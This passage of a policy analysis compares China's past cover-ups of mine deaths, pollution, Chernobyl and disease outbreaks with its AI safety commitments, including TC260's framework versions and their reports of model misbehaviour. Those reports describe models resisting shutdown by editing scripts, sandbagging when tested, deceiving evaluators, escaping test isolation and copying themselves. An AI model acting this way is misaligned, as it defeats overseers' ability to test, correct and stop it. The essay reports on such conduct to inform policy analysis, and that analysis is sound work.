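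If a province's ceiling is 500 deaths and officials report honestly, luck largely determines whether the year ends at 495 or 505. Across many provinces and years, totals just above the ceiling should therefore be about as common as totals just below it. Fisman and Wang instead found a sharp break, with many totals just below the ceiling and few just above. Some officials may have closed dangerous sites late in the year, but real precautions could hardly have produced so many totals just under the limit. The test detects manipulation only near the ceiling, so it cannot measure the total number of deaths officials hid.

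Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found that workers at politically connected Chinese firms died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected firms. The difference also appeared when they compared the same firm at different times, so more dangerous work at connected firms does not fully explain it. The difference was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to win promotion. Those targets may have made regulators stricter, but the evidence from the death ceilings suggests that they may also have led regulators to hide more deaths.

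Fisman and Wang also looked at reports of major safety violations. In years when no worker died, connected firms had fewer reported violations than other firms. In years with a fatal accident, the two groups had the same rate. The most likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked violations at connected firms until a death made them impossible to ignore.

Air pollution provides the clearest test of what happens when the central government stops relying on local officials. For years, local governments reported pollution figures that also affected how their superiors judged them. The central government then introduced automatic monitors, which cities began using on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after each switch, in 654 separate comparisons. Because the air should not change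 on the day a city replaces its equipment, a sudden jump in the figures suggests false reporting beforehand.

Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The old figures had therefore missed roughly a quarter to a third of the pollution. According to the American Economic Association, the estimated change was an increase in more than 70% of cities, which suggests manipulation was widespread, though only 33 of the individual increases were statistically significant. In an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues also found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. New instruments might read higher for technical reasons, but that would not obviously explain the link with poverty.

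People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after automation. False figures had misled Beijing and had apparently also kept people from protecting themselves.

A centralised state can thus get better information without a free press or elections, as long as its leaders want the information and a machine can collect it. However, local officials could still tamper with the machines. In Xi'an, environmental officials who could no longer change the numbers in reports stuffed cotton yarn into air monitors to lower the readings, and courts convicted them in 2017.

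### Chernobyl

In late 1983, more than two years before the Chernobyl disaster, engineers were starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania. They found that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers knew about this result, but nobody properly explained the danger to the operators at Chernobyl. In 1992 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, concluded that faults in the reactor's design had contributed far more to the accident than Soviet officials first admitted.

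Early on Saturday 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant pressed the emergency shutdown button at the end of a test, and the reactor exploded. About 49,000 people in the nearby town of Pripyat went on with a normal weekend until the authorities evacuated them some 36 hours later.

On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. Kyiv held its May Day parade as usual, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not address the country about the accident until 14 May. Meanwhile, children in the affected areas drank milk containing radioactive iodine, a major cause of the thousands of thyroid cancers that followed.

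The two delays had different causes. The leadership learned of the reactor explosion within hours and chose to tell the public little. The 1983 warning concerned a technical problem that had not yet hurt anyone, and secrecy around nuclear power kept the warning from people who could have used it.

### SARS

SARS is a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus. The first known patient fell ill in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong, on 16 November 2002. Under Chinese rules at the time, an infectious disease outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry or an office it had authorised announced it.

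On 27 January 2003, a team of experts sent a report on the disease later named SARS to Guangdong's health bureau. According to Yanzhong Huang, a scholar of Chinese public health, the report was labelled "top secret", and for three days no official authorised to open it was available. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but many staff had already left for the Chinese New Year. Provincial officials first spoke publicly on 11 February, 87 days after the first known case, and reported 305 cases and five deaths.

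Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangzhou stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong. Other guests caught the virus and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In early April, China's health minister announced that the disease was under control and that Beijing had only a dozen cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew that one hospital in the city had about 60. He wrote to two television channels, but neither broadcast his letter. *Time* magazine published his account on 8 April.

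On 20 April the government raised Beijing's case count from 37 to more than 300 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor. It then mobilised quickly, building a 1,000-bed hospital in about a week. By July 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared the outbreak contained, after 774 deaths worldwide.

### Wuhan and the direct reporting system

In 2004 China began running an online system designed to stop local officials from sitting on this kind of news. Hospitals could enter cases of infectious disease, and the national disease control centre in Beijing could see them at once. Sixteen years after SARS, a new coronavirus tested it:

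| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early December 2019 | The first known patients in Wuhan fall ill. |
| 27 December | Zhang Jixian, a hospital doctor, reports unusual cases of pneumonia, and her hospital informs local health officials. |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals an internal notice, which leaks online. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warns former classmates. |
| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases and reports no clear evidence that the disease spreads between people. |
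| 3 January 2020 | Police make Li sign a reprimand for making false statements. |
| 14 January | National health officials privately warn their provincial counterparts that the situation is grave, as the Associated Press later reported from internal documents. |
| 20 January | Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist, confirms on state television that the virus spreads between people. |
| 23 January | The government closes off Wuhan. |

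The reporting system quickly passed on reports of known diseases, but this disease was new. A doctor had to recognise that a pneumonia was unusual, and the hospital had to decide to enter the case. *The New York Times* reported in March 2020 that local officials had told hospitals to clear such cases with them first, which restored the local approval the system was meant to remove. Unlike pollution monitors, which took readings without anyone's permission, the system depended on people who had reasons to hesitate to report cases.

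In early January, the official diagnostic criteria also emphasised a link to a seafood market where many early patients had worked or shopped. Doctors therefore tended to miss patients infected elsewhere, whose cases could have shown that the virus was spreading between people.

Better reporting would have solved only part of the problem, because Beijing knew about the outbreak by 31 December. For almost three more weeks, the authorities did not tell the public that the virus was spreading between people, partly because the evidence was incomplete and partly because local officials would not speak without permission. On 27 January, Wuhan's mayor told state television that a local government could release such information only with authorisation. He estimated that about five million people had left the city by then.

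Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020) modelled travel and infection in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*. They estimated that acting one week earlier would have cut China's cases by 66% by the end of February, and acting three weeks earlier by 95%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and on the government having known enough to act.

### Fast containment and democratic failures

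After 20 January, China's government confined tens of millions of people to their homes or cities and built a hospital in under two weeks. Knutsen and Kolvani quote the WHO, which called the response "the most ambitious, agile and aggressive disease containment effort in history". By 19 March, China reported no new local infections, while the virus was spreading rapidly through Italy and the United States. Even if the official figures were too low, the lockdown stopped a fast-growing epidemic. Knutsen and Kolvani also cite research that found democracies waited for more deaths before imposing restrictions.

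Centralised states do not always conceal outbreaks. In 2013, Chinese scientists identified the first human infections with H7N9 bird flu, and within days the government notified the WHO and shared the virus's genetic sequence. Vietnam, another one-party state, was the first country to contain SARS in 2003, and it reported only 35 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Histories of famous disasters can be misleading because they leave out warnings that worked.

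But the power to contain an outbreak can lead a government to keep a policy for too long. China maintained its "zero-COVID" restrictions until December 2022, then dropped them within weeks, after rare protests, while many elderly people still lacked booster vaccinations. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) uses university obituaries and internet searches to estimate that 1.87 million more people than normal died in the next two months, with a range of 0.71 million to 4.43 million. Even the lower figure is many times the government's count of COVID-19 deaths for the period. Knutsen and Kolvani, and Neumayer and Plümper, published before this wave, so their comparisons leave out a large part of China's death toll.

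Democracies conceal dangers too:

- *Fukushima, Japan:* In 2008, staff at the power company TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit its nuclear plant. The company gave the regulator this figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami destroyed the plant's defences.
- *Infected blood, United Kingdom:* From the 1970s to the early 1990s, doctors gave about 30,000 people blood or blood products infected with HIV or hepatitis C. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government and the health service had hidden the truth.
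- *Care homes, New York:* In January 2021, the state's attorney general reported that officials might have undercounted COVID-19 deaths among nursing home residents by as much as 50%.

In all three countries, an independent investigation eventually exposed what had happened. The New York investigation took less than a year, but the British one came decades too late for most victims. Independent institutions make it harder to keep concealing a disaster, though they do not guarantee that a warning arrives in time.

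Speed and openness can also go together. Taiwan, a democracy, began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and had very few deaths in the first year of the pandemic. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (2020), which draws lessons from the past thousand years, describes a republic that failed because it left too much to local authorities. The paper suggests investing in a state's capacity to prevent emergencies while strictly limiting its emergency powers.

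### From viruses and reactors to AI models

AI companies and the officials who promote them probably have the same incentive to hide bad news. The politically connected firms that Fisman and Wang studied are a closer parallel to AI companies than a city with a new virus is. Those firms' record suggests that regulators might be lenient with a favoured AI company until someone died.

A dangerous AI model may not kill anyone before it causes a catastrophe. Researchers detected hidden COVID-19 deaths because they appeared in other registers, and Swedish engineers detected Chernobyl because radiation crossed the border. A model with a dangerous ability leaves no comparable trace while it sits on a company's servers. The 1983 test at Ignalina is therefore a better analogy than the Chernobyl explosion, because a few specialists found a dangerous property before it had hurt anyone, and the people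 who most needed to know about it never properly understood it.

Following the example of the pollution monitors, the central government could test AI models itself instead of relying on developers' reports. It would have only a handful of frontier companies to watch, compared with thousands of hospitals in the disease reporting system. But each company would have to give officials the same model that it used internally. Unlike air pollution, a model might also behave differently when monitored, since some can already distinguish tests from real use.

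Outsiders could supply some of the missing information. Anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model after its release, much as Forsmark's detectors picked up Soviet radiation. But nobody abroad can test a model that a company keeps for its own use.

China's ability to contain a crisis would help most if a dangerous model ran only on servers inside the country, because the government could order the company running it to switch it off. It would help much less once people abroad had downloaded an open-weight model. Wuhan's lockdown worked despite starting weeks late because infected people recover and stop spreading the virus, whereas copies of a model do not disappear on their own.

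## Official documents: what China has committed to on catastrophic AI risk

China's government could test frontier models itself or order a company to switch one off, but it will do so only if its leaders think the danger is serious enough to justify it. Official documents are the most accessible evidence of what they think. Since 2023, Chinese officials have written about catastrophic AI risk more often and in more detail, but their most detailed texts are not binding.

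| Date | Text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Directs officials |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | None |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | None |
| September 2024 | Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | None |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | Directs officials |
| September 2025 | Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and a guide to AI emergencies | None |
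| October 2025 | AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | Binding, but without detailed duties for companies |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | None |
| September 2026 | Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | None |
| In drafting | Mandatory standard on the safety of agents | Binding once issued |
| Under discussion | General AI law | Binding once passed |

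A text that directs officials can change what ministries do, but it gives companies no new legal duties.

### Early warnings, mostly for foreign audiences

The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The risks it listed were mainly lost jobs, invasions of privacy and threats to social stability, and it told officials to minimise risks and keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Chinese leaders and spokesmen still use that phrase, so a speech that contains it is not necessarily about AI escaping human control.

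By 2023, Chinese diplomats were discussing that danger explicitly. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of their statements. In July, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must always be able to stop it. In October, the foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In November, China, the United States and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, recognising that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental.

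The declaration included no inspections or penalties, and the initiative was only a proposal. Neither document imposed requirements on Chinese companies.

### Loss of control enters domestic guidance

In September 2024, TC260 released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the framework was the first Chinese document to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario. In it, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control.

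The document gave the scenario little prominence. A table in DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) lists uncontrollable AI as one of the "ethical" risks, alongside discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. DLA Piper notes that TC260 sorted risks by type, whereas the European Union's AI Act ranks them by severity. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a "toolbox" that prepared for more detailed rules.

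In February 2025 the government added AI to its general plan for national emergencies. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note that the plan lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents next to earthquakes and infectious diseases, and conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risk. One item on a list may be too little to support that conclusion. Because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", a huge data leak or a wave of fake videos could also count. Zhang and colleagues also set a fairly low threshold for catastrophe, which by their definition could involve dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

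Two months later, Xi told a Politburo study session that China should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. His remarks make it more likely that the leadership had large accidents in mind, although he did not describe any.

TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. CNA reports that TC260 now described a scenario in which an AI system's intelligence suddenly leaps and the system then gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

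In version 2.0, TC260 also addressed misuse, warning that society could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons because models absorb it during training. Sheehan and Singer saw growing official concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version also added principles for grading risks.

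### The four phases of an emergency

Alongside version 2.0, TC260 issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services. It follows the four phases that China's Emergency Response Law sets out for all disasters. An AI emergency might involve an agent copying itself onto outside servers and resisting shutdown.

In *prevention and preparedness*, the developer would decide in advance which test results require stronger safeguards, and officials would agree on who does what in a crisis. In *monitoring and early warning*, tests or activity logs would show the agent trying to copy itself. *Response and rescue* would mean cutting off its access to computers and warning other companies. In *recovery and reconstruction*, investigators would work out why the safeguards failed and change them.

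TC260's guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It recommends that companies automatically monitor what users type into a model and what the model produces. Much of this concerns ordinary failures of a public service, such as an attacker tampering with a model. Zhang and colleagues propose measures that would prepare each phase for a catastrophe:

| Phase | Provisions in current rules and guidance | Procedures that Zhang and colleagues propose |
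|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Security assessment and filing before a public launch | Capability thresholds set in advance, each with its own safeguards |
| Warn | Monitoring of users' requests and the model's answers | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring of data centres for AI systems copying themselves |
| Respond | Incident reporting, and steps that depend on severity | Suspension of access to a dangerous model, including inside the company |
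| Recover | Companies' reviews of their own response | Investigations that do not seek to blame anyone, and regular exercises |

The largest gaps are in prevention and warning. Filing does not catch models that become dangerous during training or in-house use, and its checks focus on other harms. GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard for how developers should assess their models, lists 31 categories of risk. Zhang and colleagues say these cover content, discrimination, fair commercial practice, individual rights and reliability.

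To fill the gaps, Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require frontier safety policies. These are plans, published by developers, that name dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards that each level of capability triggers. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the plan might forbid its release until the developer had shown that its safeguards worked. Zhang and colleagues compare such plans to building codes that prevent fires, and most emergency planning to a fire escape. They want the plans to be compulsory partly because companies can abandon voluntary ones. In February 2026, for example, the American developer Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

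The proposal for investigations without blame might be the hardest to carry out in China. It would make admitting a mistake less risky, and that risk is one reason officials in a hierarchy stay silent. But it would work only if engineers and officials trusted their superiors not to punish them, and after SARS and COVID-19 they have reason to doubt this.

### A law, a white paper and a low ranking

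The Cybersecurity Law's AI article of October 2025 is the only binding law in this sequence. It does not specify which capabilities companies must test for or when they must stop, though a ministry could base stricter rules on it.

Late in November the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the paper appears to be the first document issued directly by the central government to highlight the danger of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber weapons do not mention risks from AI. Concordia suggests that the government may have stressed chemicals because it had just co-hosted a workshop on them with the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. If so, recent diplomacy shaped the text more than the relative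 size of the dangers did.

In the same month, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a report on AI safety that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated loss of control over human-level AI a "medium-low" priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, at "medium", because they are common, though less serious.

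Under this method, a danger from technology that does not yet exist gets lower priority both because it is unlikely and because the technology is immature. That makes sense if the government can prepare quickly once the danger comes closer, but if safeguards take years to develop, it would start too late. CAICT partly recognised this problem, since it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

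The ranking is advice from CAICT, a think tank, rather than a decision by the ministry. It is still useful evidence because, unlike diplomats' warnings, it is meant to help officials set priorities. CAICT published it before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked real companies.

### Agents, and Xi's speech in Shanghai

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT issued a policy on AI agents. CNA reports that the policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. Users must be told about an agent's autonomous decisions and must have the final say over them.

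The document's legal force is uncertain because CNA describes it both as a policy and as rules, and only departmental rules would bind companies. A requirement to "improve" an ability is also hard to enforce unless someone specifies how well an agent must perform.

On 17 July 2026, Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the translation MIRI quotes, he said AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and called for constantly improving the measures that prevent loss of control. He wanted laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He had asked for much the same monitoring and emergency systems in April 2025, but in Shanghai he publicly connected them with loss of control.

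Officials below him became more specific. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems.

China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. According to CNA, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first such standard. It could turn the May policy's general aims into requirements that an inspector can check, but the drafters have not yet decided what those requirements will be.

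### What version 3.0 contains

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. In the preface, it writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. In 2024 TC260 presented loss of control as something that might happen one day, but it now regards one possible cause as already visible.

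The passage on models' behaviour is the most concrete. According to TC260, a model pursuing a goal may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, actively deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse users' instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of three kinds of incident:

- Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
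- Some recognised that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result.
- Some exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, broke through its isolation and hacked into real systems outside.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and raises doubts about whether safety tests work. The doubt about tests is an important admission because China's system relies heavily on testing before launch. In a later passage, TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate task might launch a cyberattack on its own initiative, which in a severe case could cause a large incident without warning.

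The framework's opening principles also go further than before. TC260 promises timely action against risks to human survival and supports research into rules on catastrophic AI risk that countries could agree on. Its principle on preventing loss of control lists laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi had given almost exactly the same list in a speech two months earlier, so the speech shaped an official document despite having no legal force.

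However, TC260 calls promoting innovation the framework's "first task" and, in the same sentence, calls preventing risk the starting point and goal of its work. The wording adapts an old Party slogan that development is the first task, so TC260 may not have made a new decision to put innovation above safety. Still, an official choosing between delaying a model and helping a company keep up with its rivals would find more support in the framework for helping the company.

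### How the framework grades risks

TC260 wants safeguards to match the level of risk, which it grades by where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. According to the Korean OhmyNews commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, there are five levels, and individual industries are to work out detailed rules.

An AI system that helped run power grids across the country would score highly on all three criteria. A more capable model that only its developer's engineers could use might score highly only on intelligence, since it would have few users and no public application. Its final grade would depend on how much weight assessors gave to intelligence. Assessment under a frontier safety policy would instead depend on what the model could do, whether or not anyone had released it. The framework's grading is better suited to the dangers of widely used products than to those of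 a model that escapes during development.

The framework has a separate appendix on agents. According to OhmyNews, it recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a human approve high-risk actions. When an agent is retired, the operator should cancel its credentials and shut down any processes still running. These steps would make it easier to trace and stop an agent that misbehaves. They would help less against an agent capable enough to steal another's credentials, which TC260 lists as a risk.

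Version 3.0 is voluntary. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when overseeing companies. Ignoring it would therefore break no law, but could draw scrutiny from regulators.

Parts of the testing system it describes are also unfinished. In a 2026 report on China National Radio's website (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China urgently needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and hidden vulnerabilities in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

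### Beijing rejects a slowdown

In the days before TC260 released version 3.0, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for frontier development to slow down, and Elon Musk supported them. Chinese state media responded angrily. CNA reports that an editorial in the *Global Times* called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. On 14 September, the day TC260 published its warnings about self-improving AI, an editorial in *China Daily* accused the Americans of a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance.

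The foreign ministry was more measured, accepting the danger but not the Americans' approach to it. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" on 14 September. The next day, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), he said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. He added that no country or company could solve the problem alone, and that the UN should have the main role.

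Since early 2026, the government has encouraged every industry to adopt AI, which it hopes will drive economic growth. CNA notes that China can still hold products back when officials think the rules are not ready. In 2023, companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its measures on generative AI. Those measures were largely about content, and China has not announced a similar delay over dangerous capabilities.

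### The missing general law

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023. The legislature's later work plans were vaguer, and at the end of 2025 Concordia judged that the law was still under consideration but not urgent. The NDRC has since promised to speed up work on the law.

Two groups of legal scholars have written their own model laws, one led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In an essay that Concordia summarises, Zhou argues that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival and that the State Council should have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of certain high-risk technologies. He wants strict conditions on this "safety valve" to prevent abuse, and would add it only after China has passed a general law. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general law at all.

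A law that said who may stop an AI project, and on what evidence, could let Chinese officials act without waiting for permission when they might have only hours. Xi could halt a project without such a law, but other officials might wait, as Wuhan's officials did in January 2020 when they needed permission to tell the public about a new virus.

### Does China mean it?

MIRI, an American non-profit that wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, reads the official statements as evidence that China has consistently been willing to cooperate on AI governance since at least 2017. But MIRI selected the statements to show this willingness, and it mixes remarks by state leaders with those of scientists who do not speak for the government. It also published them in July 2026, before Beijing rejected the American calls for a slowdown.

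Concordia AI, which works in Beijing and Singapore, also thinks the concern is real. CNA quotes Tse as saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but describe and rank them differently. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report on threats to human survival, but the official summaries of the conference's main sessions did not mention AI safety. Concordia inferred in its newsletter that experts, rather than top leaders, were still driving the discussion. Xi's speech eight months later suggests that this has begun to change.

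On a more sceptical reading, the documents mainly serve Party control and China's standing abroad. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) explains that TC260's job is to turn top-level policies into instructions for industry. In 2023, for instance, TC260 told developers how to remove sensitive political content from training data. OhmyNews observes that version 3.0 of the framework includes illegal information, "cognitive warfare" and other threats to the political and social order alongside the catastrophic risks that worry Americans. TC260 also lists foreign export controls on chips and software among AI's inherent risks, and names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, as an authoritative forum for governing AI.

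Both motives can be present in one document. A government that cared only about control and prestige would still have made the speeches at the UN and signed the Bletchley Declaration, because they required little of China and improved its image. Those texts are therefore weak evidence of concern.

Such a government would have had less reason to publish some parts of version 3.0. TC260 admits that users can remove the safeguards from open-source models and that developers cannot repair every copy. This is awkward for China, whose companies rely on these models to compete abroad. An official's acknowledgement of gaps in testing is also unflattering. These admissions and the emergency guide, which TC260 wrote for Chinese companies rather than foreign diplomats, suggest that at least the specialists are worried.

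But the specialists' concern has not yet constrained Chinese developers much. No document in the sequence requires a company to delay a model because it could help someone make a weapon or escape control. This may be partly because officials believed the danger was distant, as CAICT's ranking implies. That explanation has become weaker since September 2026, because TC260 now describes models deceiving evaluators and breaking out of tests as things that have already happened.

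Trivium, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, thinks China accepts that the risk is real but will not accept limits on its own progress. This fits the events of September 2026 better than either of the simpler readings. It is less clear whether China would refuse every limit. The proposals it rejected came from American companies that were ahead, and a slowdown on their terms could have preserved their lead. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to an obvious danger that everyone had ignored. If he meant it, Beijing might consider limits that also applied to the United States.

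The standard on agents will be a better test of the government's commitment than another speech. If it requires companies to prove that they can interrupt an agent, and keeps those that fail off the market, the government will have given something up to reduce the risk. The sceptics will have a stronger case if the standard mainly requires agents to have identity numbers and avoid forbidden topics.

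## Studies of policymaking: how decisions are made inside the Chinese state

Official documents record what ministries agreed to publish, but not who objected or what each side gave up. To find out, researchers interview people close to the process, compare drafts with final texts, and trace the ideas in a rule back to whoever first proposed them. But few Chinese officials speak on the record, so researchers depend heavily on scholars and other outsiders, who may overrate their own influence. Tracing ideas back from existing rules also misses proposals that officials quietly dropped.

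### Bargaining beneath one leadership

In the 1980s the American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how China made decisions about energy, including the Three Gorges Dam. They found that policies changed as ministries and provinces negotiated over them. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order, and a project needs the consent of everyone whose money, land or staff it uses. Nobody may challenge the leadership, but the bodies beneath it bargain over whatever it has not settled, an arrangement scholars call "fragmented authoritarianism".

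Chinese ministries compete for influence over AI policy. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains that they compete even over the order in which they sign a major regulation, because the order is one measure of a ministry's influence and affects budgets and promotions.

The CAC wrote the first AI rules because they concerned online content, which it exists to control. Sheehan (2023) reports in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the CAC often borrows experts from bodies under other ministries, such as the MIIT's think tank, to help draft a rule. It then asks those ministries to co-sign the final version. Co-signing gives them a stake in the rule and adds to the staff who can enforce it. Sheehan expected the CAC's lead to weaken, and the MIIT's role to grow, as regulation moved from online content to industrial uses. According to Geopolitechs,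 the CAC has since kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates of the Safety Governance Framework, without rushing to issue new binding rules.

If a company's new model could break into the software that runs a power grid, the CAC (which handles filing), the MIIT (industrial standards), the Ministry of Public Security (cybercrime) and the Ministry of State Security (foreign threats) could each claim the case or wait for another to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from mid-2026, finds that no Chinese body both specialises in evaluating frontier models and has authority across all these fields. The ministries that could stop a model's release lack the testers, who work at institutes without that power. The briefing describes a similar gap in the United States.

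Responsibility for AI is also divided among senior leaders. Cai Qi oversees the CAC, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning, and another vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, oversees industry. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" because overlapping agencies check one another.

Having several rival agencies makes coordination harder, but it may help Xi Jinping learn about problems. If the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) played down a danger to protect the industry, a warning could still reach him through the Cyberspace Administration of China or the armed forces, which have their own groups monitoring commercial technology. A rival ministry might gain from reporting what the MIIT had missed.

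### Local governments with money at stake

After the State Council published its AI plan in 2017, provinces and cities wrote their own strategies, built research parks and competed for companies with subsidies. Many already had the means to invest. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese governments created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the 2017 plan directed this system towards AI. The government of Liaoning, a province in the industrial north-east, wants the province's AI industry to reach 100 billion yuan by 2027.

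A city that has invested in a developer loses money if an inspector delays the developer's model. The situation resembles that of the politically connected firms whose safety violations inspectors seemed to overlook until a worker died. A local government could plausibly shield an AI company from a safety rule in the same way, but Singer and Sheehan do not document a case of this.

Local officials can also control a company closely when they want to. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening its potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly surrendered their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. These measures protected the company's technology and talent but did not include testing whether its models were dangerous, and they could make employees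 more afraid to warn outsiders.

### Where the ideas come from

Xi sometimes takes personal charge of a policy, as he did with zero-COVID. In 2023, Sheehan found no sign that Xi had done so with AI regulation. State media did not credit him with the rules, and the provisions often came from think tanks and academics. Xi could still have rejected anything he disliked, and his role may have grown since he began to speak publicly about loss of control over AI.

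*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) examines the origins of two early rules. The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms began with the Party's alarm about Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose the stories readers saw. In 2020, a magazine article drawing on research by Chinese sociologists described how delivery companies' algorithms exploited and endangered couriers. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for workers scheduled by algorithms.

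Companies influenced the second rule, on deepfakes. Tencent promoted the blander term "deep synthesis", which regulators adopted in the rule's title.

The couriers' case suggests that a Chinese regulation can address a problem the Party was not looking for if journalists and scholars can document it. They could hardly document problems with a model that a company has never released.

### The 2023 generative AI measures, from draft to final text

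The CAC published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the draft a "makeshift effort" to assert control over what chatbots produced. The public had until 10 May to comment. The CAC approved a revised text internally on 23 May and released it in July, co-signed by six other agencies.

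Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compare the two versions, and Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China’s Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* lists several requirements that the CAC dropped. These were the main changes that made the rules looser:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must ensure it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve its quality |
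| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Companies must work to make it more accurate and reliable |
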